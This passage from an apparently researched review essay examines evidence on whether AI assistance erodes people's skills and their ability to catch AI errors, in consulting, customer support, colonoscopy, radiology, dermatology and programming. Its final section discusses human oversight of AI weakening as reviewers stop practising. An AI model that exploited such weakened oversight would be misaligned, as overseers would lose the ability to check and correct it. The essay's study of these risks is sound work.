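Wiles and colleagues compared the work of 487 consultants with that of 44 data scientists from the same firm, who worked without AI. GPT-4 couldn't solve any of the tasks by itself, but it raised the consultants' scores by 49 percentage points on the coding task, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. On the coding task, consultants with AI scored 14 points below the data scientists, compared with 63 points below for consultants without it.

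Afterwards, both groups of consultants answered five questions without AI, on topics such as the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses and how to select rows of data in Python. Those who had used GPT-4 did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that lets people lift heavy loads only while they wear it.

The comparison is apt, but the consultants with AI also did no worse than the others, so they didn't miss out on anything the others had learned. Five questions may be too few to detect a modest difference in either direction. They also covered general topics, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested the concepts that their two tasks required.

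The two trials' results may also differ because the people without AI learned more in one than in the other. Most of Shen and Tamkin's programmers without AI solved both tasks and learned from doing so. The consultants without AI mostly got stuck, and none completed the coding task perfectly, so they may have learned little from working without it. If this is right, using AI reduces learning most on work that is hard for people but within their reach. Nobody has tested this by giving the same people tasks of varying difficulty.

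The consultants did become overconfident in GPT-4 after working with it. Wiles and colleagues asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems, such as choosing the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. On the four problems it couldn't solve, the consultants who had just used it rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did, even though they had spent up to three hours on tasks that GPT-4 would get wrong on its own. The test problems are out of date, but a newcomer to a field may well judge a current model the same way, by how much it helped rather than where it failed.

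BCG employed several of the researchers and paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment, and another researcher worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. Both companies benefit if firms believe that AI lets consultants do technical work, so there is more reason to be cautious about the large gains with AI than about the failure to find any learning.

### When the assistant goes down

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from a customer-support department. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who handled text chats for a large business-software company, answering customers' questions about matters such as payroll, taxes and account access. The company gradually introduced an assistant that read each conversation and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. The assistant raised the number of problems they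 solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the newest and least skilled. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could take. During these outages, workers finished conversations 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got the assistant, which suggests they had not merely been copying from it. Workers who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster.

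The estimates are rough and, taken literally, imply that the assistant's users improved more when it was broken than when it was working, since their conversations were only 10% to 15% shorter on normal days. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that customers may have had different kinds of problems during outages. They also couldn't tell which of these conversations solved the customer's problem, and a short conversation may have left it unsolved. Speed is a narrower measure than the quizzes in the other studies, because a worker may have learned to ask the right questions in the right order without understanding payroll tax any better.

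Still, the results suggest that relying on AI doesn't always prevent learning. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning became faster during AI outages, while those who had mostly ignored it showed no improvement without it, even after months. But among the programmers learning Trio, those who accepted the assistant's output as given seemed to learn least.

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that feedback explains the difference. A support worker who tries a suggested reply sees at once how the customer reacts and can use what she learned with the next customer, while a student who copies a solution gets no such response. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why only the workers who tried the suggestions improved. Tsipursky grants that the feedback explanation is a hypothesis, since none of these studies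 varied the feedback people received.

The AI's output also differs. A suggested reply is an example of exactly what the worker will have to write next time, and she soon gets to practice because two subjects make up half of all the conversations. She also has to read each suggestion and decide whether it fits, and on average the workers rejected more than 60% of them. A finished piece of code is an example of good code, but it doesn't show how to find out why bad code fails, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in debugging. If this explanation is right, people can learn from an AI's output when they need to produce the same kind of thing themselves, but they learn much less when they need to master the steps that led to it.

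The length of the studies may matter as much as the kind of work. The support workers used their assistant every day for months, while the programmers, puzzle solvers and consultants used theirs in a single experiment. The support workers showed almost no gain after a month, so an afternoon-long trial would have missed their later gain.

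## Do trained professionals lose skills they already had?

The experiments with students, programmers and consultants mostly tested people on things new to them. Testing for deskilling requires records from before people had AI, which clinics that perform colonoscopies often keep. Researchers in Poland, Japan and Norway have used these records to test whether doctors who work with AI get worse at finding growths in the bowel without it. The doctors in Poland got worse, while those in Japan didn't, and the stronger ones there improved. In Norway, doctors did about as well after they stopped using the software as they had before they got it.

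### Finding polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining on a screen while slowly drawing the tube out. She is looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. According to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas in a single examination, either because the camera never shows them or because the doctor sees one and doesn't recognise it. Detection software helps with recognition by drawing a box around anything in the live video that resembles a polyp. The doctor still has to point the camera at the right places and decide whether each box marks a real polyp.

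The usual measure of a doctor's skill at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones, so if a clinic starts seeing younger patients, its rate will fall even if its doctors are as skilled as before.

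In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 44.7% with AI software and 36.7% without it (cited in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### The fall in Poland

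*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI detection software for a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare the doctors' work in the three months before the software arrived with their work in the three months after, on days when it was off.

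The doctors' detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he suspects the doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

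The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per procedure as before, and they found eight cancers, compared with six in the earlier period. These growths are too rare for the figures to rule out a decline, but the adenomas the doctors missed may have been mostly minor.

The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the clinics introduced the AI software to 1,382 afterwards, including procedures that used it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tiredness or lack of time alone could have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. The study can't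 test this explanation because the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

The patients may have changed too. Those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but for more than a third of patients they didn't know why the doctor had ordered the procedure. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the trial randomly assigned all the later patients who were examined without AI.

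The results on days with AI are another reason for doubt. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working without the software, using it should have made up for much of the loss. A change in patients or workload would lower the rate both with and without AI, as would a general loss of vigilance if the software was too weak to compensate for it.

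Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. They suggest that doctors in the groups without AI in earlier trials may already have lost skill by using AI at other times, which would make it look more useful than it is. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The fall was also very uneven. At the clinic with the highest rate before AI (39.7%), the rate dropped by about 12 percentage points. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. A doctor's sex probably doesn't matter here. People with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large drops at the best clinics. This tendency can't explain why the average for all 19 doctors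 fell, unless the whole group happened to have an unusually good autumn.

### A lost skill or a changed habit

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study gives this some support. It found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching. Without AI, a doctor with that habit would miss polyps that she could still recognise if she looked for them. Similarly, some people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues stopped trying after ten minutes with a chatbot, although they could still read.

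van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call the change "skill reallocation". On their account, doctors who can count on the software spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole lining or judging what they find. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did this. If they did, it didn't help them find adenomas on AI-free days. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and say that researchers still need to find out whether the effect is genuine.

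### No decline in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference report on the same study, gives detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

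To see whether doctors changed over time, the researchers grouped the procedures done without AI into blocks of 50 and kept a running score of how the doctors' adenoma detection compared with a set standard. Doctors who had a detection rate of at least 25% before the software was introduced got better at working without it. Doctors with lower rates showed no significant change. Their score stayed between the limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as proof that their skill stayed the same.

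The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) goes too far in calling this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. All the doctors worked with AI some of the time, so the study can't show how much they would have improved in three years without it. The doctors included no beginners, and the team included developers of the software, as the editorial acknowledges. The editorial also says the decline in Poland occurred especially among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

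The patients in the two kinds of room may not have been as alike as the matching suggests. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suspect that the software draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that there were only 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other. They add that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the software would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them. They think the patients probably differed in some way the matching missed. If so, the matching could also have missed changes in the patients over the three years, which could have made the doctors look better or worse.

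### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp that looked at least 5 millimetres wide, rather than procedures that found adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. This measure leaves out the tiny polyps that account for much of AI's benefit.

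The seven newer doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found such polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. They appear to have kept more than half of the gain mostly because three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. The final figure therefore comes almost entirely from the other four, who were better to begin with. Calculated from the published results, the rates for those four were 37.5% before AI, 44.5% with it and 38.8% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases.

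The six experienced doctors' results hardly changed, at 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Since AI didn't improve their results, they may not have relied on it much, which would explain why removing it made little difference. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such software, and some of the doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

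Orzeszko and colleagues report a more lasting benefit among trainees. They compared three Polish doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures each after training, the AI-trained doctors had a detection rate of 35.5% and the others 30.3%, the opposite of what never-skilling would predict. But with only three doctors in each group, one or two unusually careful people could have produced the difference, no matter how many patients they saw.

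### Comparing the three studies

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 7 newer, 6 experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, half with AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before AI, then on AI-free days for three months | In rooms without AI, over three years | Before AI, then after giving it up |
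| What counted as a find | An adenoma | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Change in unaided work | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline, stronger doctors improved | No significant change in either group |

The studies differ most in when they tested the doctors. In Poland and Japan, the doctors were still using AI at other times. In Norway they had stopped, and any habit of waiting for the software may have worn off during the months of the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found no loss although Budzyń and colleagues did. It doesn't explain the Japanese result, but the doctors there had three years to improve for other reasons, and a dip in the first few months might not stand out over that period.

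The Polish and Norwegian results also conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise. The true rate after AI could plausibly be from about 23% to 31%, compared with 28.3% before, so a loss of two to five percentage points would fit both studies if their measures are comparable. Yuichi Mori is an author of both papers and of the Japanese conference report, so this is not a dispute between rival camps.

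None of the three studies had a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. In Poland, including a few clinics without the software would have shown whether detection rates fell everywhere that winter, as patients came off the waiting lists. The Polish result is therefore a reason to take deskilling seriously but a poor estimate of its size. The other two studies make it unlikely that detection software always causes a large and lasting loss of skill. Doctors may still search less carefully on days when the software is off, and a study like the Polish one with a comparison group could test this.

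### Other professions

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Only the Polish study measured how well doctors work without AI after using it. The search missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies and may have missed others, but such measurements are evidently rare.

Radiologists are an obvious group to test for lost skills. Sánchez's review describes a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women in which AI raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Radiologists who read that many fewer mammograms get much less practice, but the trial results in the review don't include how well they now read without AI. Other experiments in the review tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice from AI, which is a different problem because wrong advice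 can mislead even a radiologist who has lost no skill.

Scientific American reports signs that deskilling is beginning in computer science as well as in medicine. But the evidence that programmers are losing skills they already had is mainly self-reported, for example in Anthropic's survey of its engineers. The trial in which engineers used the Trio library measured how well they learned something new. The studies of accountants and pilots concern older kinds of automation.

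Surveys of clinicians mostly measure fear of losing skills. Many US physicians worry about this, and they may be right, but people are often wrong about how AI has affected them, as the students in Turkey were. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Clinicians might be uncomfortable because they have lost a skill, or only because they miss a familiar tool.

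Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, tells Tanner he used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. A missing skill can become less important when the technology improves enough to deal with its own failures. Detection software can't do that yet, because it can only mark polyps that the doctor brings into view, and a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may expose fewer of them.

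### Recovery after AI use stops

None of the three colonoscopy studies measured a loss of skill and then tested whether the doctors regained it. Budzyń and colleagues found a decline but didn't follow the doctors through a period without AI. Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors after they stopped using AI, but had no evidence that these doctors had lost any skill, because the doctors used the software throughout the middle phase and were never tested without it during that time. The studies of Finnish accountants and Boeing 747 pilots didn't test recovery either. Old experiments on typing suggest that people relearn quickly, but this may not apply to reading a moving video of the bowel, which is a very different task.

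A proper test would measure doctors before they have AI, on AI-free days during the period when they use it, and after they stop. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. Such trials would need many doctors and thousands of patients. A doctor whose skill hasn't changed can easily find adenomas in 25 of one hundred patients and 35 of the next hundred, so a hospital that checks one doctor's last hundred procedures can't tell whether a six-point drop reflects lost skill or chance.

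## How well do people catch AI errors, and how much does expertise help?

Nobody tested whether the Polish doctors who found fewer adenomas without AI were still good at noticing when AI is wrong. Researchers measure this skill by giving people AI output that contains known errors and counting how often they accept the errors. People accept many of them. Experts usually accept fewer than novices, but their advantage ranges from modest to very large. Most of the direct tests come from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with an agreed diagnosis.

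### Breast scans and skin photographs

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 20 residents, doctors still training to be radiologists. The residents read 15 written reports of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or annual screening. Half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The table combines the residents' results with the 2023 figures,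 which Sánchez reports.

| Participants | Share of AI suggestions that were wrong | Correct decisions when AI was right | Correct decisions when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (2023) | 30% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (2023) | 30% | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (2023) | 30% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents in years 1 to 3 (2026) | 50% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
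| Residents in years 4 and 5 (2026) | 50% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at these results would have seen almost no benefit from experience. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

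Wrong advice hardly hurt the senior residents' performance, although they had far less experience than the veterans of 2023. The tasks probably explain this. The residents read the findings in words, so they could see when a risk estimate clashed with the report, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. They also didn't see a run of correct answers at the start that could have built their trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior residents typically gave the wrong estimates a confidence rating of 1, while junior residents gave them a 3. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to check, which fits this explanation.

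The junior residents made serious mistakes. They chose the right plan 92% of the time when the AI correctly estimated a cancer's risk, but only 48% of the time when the estimate was wrong. However, each group had only ten people, and ChatGPT wrote the cases.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell photographs of harmless moles from those of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI assisting them was wrong on two of every twelve images. On those images, seeing only the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, and seeing it with a language model's explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points.

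The team also tested 153 primary care doctors. Their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department. But the doctors had the harder task of naming the disease, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Better evidence that experience helps comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it.

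### Not knowing enough

People may miss an AI error because they don't know enough to recognise it, don't look for it, or are wrongly sure that the answer is right. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) come close to separating lack of knowledge from the other two causes in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They gave 111 medical students early in their training 25 multiple-choice questions, with no explanation, a correct AI explanation, or a plausible but misleading one.

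In *Study* (Solan, 2026), the students got 21% right with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. If the questions had five options, as such exam questions often do, blind guessing would score 20%, so the unaided students knew almost nothing that could help them. The misleading explanations steered students to a particular wrong option, which made up 70% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% for students with no explanation. Correct explanations surprisingly made little difference, perhaps because they pointed less clearly to an answer. Every explanation in the misleading group was false, so the result can't show how much harm an AI that is usually right would do.

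Even experienced programmers may lack the knowledge needed to catch a particular error. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) reports a survey of developers who use tools that predict their next edit. About 81% had seen the tool suggest insecure code. To recognise such suggestions, developers with security knowledge seemed to also need practice at spotting violations in real code. Experienced programmers without that knowledge rarely noticed security flaws. These are developers' own reports, so they may not match what the same people would catch in a test.

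Some errors are hard for any expert to see from a single case. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, and more clinical skill would not have let them judge the model's overall accuracy, which required records from thousands of patients.

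### Not looking

People who know enough to catch an error may still miss it because AI changes where they look. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them.

An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review shows how much AI prompts can increase omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They had the skill to find many of these cancers but missed them when no prompt appeared. Endoscopists who wait for software to mark polyps may be making the same mistake. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately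 included an unusual number of AI errors.

Programmers also often fail to look for errors. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 developers, most of whom said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet when they used it to write code, none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed security problems on their own. Experience made no visible difference, though a group of 14 is too small to rule one out.

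Warning people to check for errors doesn't help those who lack the knowledge to find them. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants knew that the researchers would evaluate their code for security. Nobody produced fully secure code in either of two tasks, with or without the coding assistant Copilot, yet most were confident that they had. On the task about encrypted connections, only three people without Copilot and one with it said their code was insecure. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these judgements, so the overconfidence wasn't limited to AI users.

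In contrast, people using AI in the 2023 experiment *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* often wrote less secure code and were more overconfident about it, according to *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026). All these results concern code that people wrote themselves or with an assistant. It is hard to find experiments that ask programmers of different skill levels to spot planted bugs in AI-written code, as radiologists had to spot wrong ratings.

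The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people less likely to catch AI errors. In the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), about 7% of cases had errors that people probably wouldn't have made without AI. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, though there may have been too few to detect a difference. Time pressure did seem to make people follow the AI's wrong output more closely.

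People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. In the skin experiment, both doctors and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

### Misplaced confidence

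People can also check an AI's answer carefully and still be persuaded when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians. Nearly all were fully trained, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and the passages it cited from medical texts. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

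The AI answered about one question in eight wrong, and none of these errors were planted. Using the AI raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

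Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease can make a wrong answer look proven. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the citations at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a citation supported it. The numbers are also small. Still, the result shows that specialists who read the evidence can be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

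Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough to catch them either, because a general warning doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

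Physicians who received only sound recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations were flawed half the time. If the flawed recommendations did not affect the second group's other cases, they lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

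AI explanations can make misplaced confidence worse, as they did among lay people judging moles, but they may help experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. But the step-by-step diagnoses were also right more often (80% against 75%), which could account for much of the 7.2 points.

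Experts can also trust their own judgment too much. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on complex cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why, but physicians may have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer in over a third of cases.

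In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

This fits the finding that people who are poor at a task defer most to AI. But Lee and colleagues asked about effort and didn't test whether anyone caught an error. People may reasonably think less about a task that AI does well, and someone confident in her ability isn't necessarily good at the task.

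*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) compared people's confidence with their results. It surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants attempted four mathematics problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with constraints, and could use ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right, and fewer thought they could prove their answer.

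Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty has moved from finding solutions to verifying them. Their study gives only weak support for this, because all participants had access to ChatGPT and people do worse on harder problems anyway. Only participants who used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the gap between confidence and accuracy may be based on different people. The accuracy figures may also come from different groups, since 95.2% matches 20 of 21 people and 47.8% matches 11 of 23.

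### How often the AI is wrong

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than hospitals would tolerate, because researchers need enough errors to study. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, a doctor who reads 100 cases will see about two errors. But people may grow suspicious of an AI that often fails and stop checking one that rarely does. Tests with many errors could therefore make people appear either more or less careful than they would be at work.

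*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) provides the best evidence for AI with a low error rate. It reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of these, pathologists made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's wrong prediction. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without AI too. Harm was rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong.

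Less experienced doctors can also benefit on balance. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, residents examined children's X-rays before and after seeing the AI's reading. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to change a correct one to a wrong one in 1.5%. If a hospital removed the AI to stop residents from following its mistakes, the residents would miss more fractures.

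### The missing experiment

These experiments show that people with more expertise often catch more errors, but they do not show that losing expertise makes people catch fewer. Senior doctors differ from junior ones in more than skill. For example, they may be more used to contradicting advice, and less capable doctors may have left the profession. A specialist who has relied on AI for two years might be slow to reach a diagnosis unaided but still recognise a wrong one. Or she might lose the habit of checking the AI's diagnoses long before she loses any knowledge.

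No published study appears to have tested whether people who lose skill through AI use then miss more AI errors. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unaided work after they had used AI, but not how they responded when the AI was wrong. The mammography experiments tested responses to wrong advice but didn't change anyone's skill. Shen and Tamkin come closer, since their programmers did worst on debugging questions after using AI, but those programmers had not learned the library beforehand.

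Suppose that biologists who can already analyse their own data take part in such a trial. For a year, a randomly chosen half give their analyses to an AI agent and the rest do their own. All of them then review the same set of AI analyses, a few of which wrongly treat leaves from one plant as independent measurements. If the AI users had become worse at unaided analysis but caught as many errors as the others, that would count against the argument that using AI weakens people's ability to check it. If they caught fewer, the researchers could tell them that some of the analyses contained a statistical error and ask them to look again. Those who then found it had stopped looking for such errors, while those who still couldn't find it had probably lost the knowledge they needed.

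## What happens to human oversight when the overseers stop practising?

An organisation can cope with one reviewer who is out of practice as long as a colleague still knows the work. It has a bigger problem if everybody hands the same work to the same AI. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and found that some were worried about this. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the difficulty a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude safely takes human oversight, meaning people who review what an AI does and have the ability and authority to correct or stop it. But reviewing Claude's code takes coding skill, which people may lose by relying on Claude.

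One engineer worried less about losing the skill itself than about becoming unable to use AI safely. Others described losing knowledge of the system because Claude goes straight to the bug. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand also reads a lot of irrelevant code, and learns from it how the whole system works. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

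Other engineers were unworried. One said they learned faster because they could test ideas faster. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. That may be right, since people relearn a skill faster than they first learn it, but a reviewer who no longer notices errors may not realise that the skill is needed. A third rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was. This is a good answer to the fear of being unable to code without AI, but someone who supervises AI needs the skill even if nobody ever codes by hand again.

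Nobody tested these engineers' skills. They volunteered, weren't anonymous, and were talking about their employer's product. Some had begun to protect their skills by occasionally doing a task by hand that they knew Claude could do. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so most of these worries came from people who still checked much of what Claude produced.

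### More code than anyone can read

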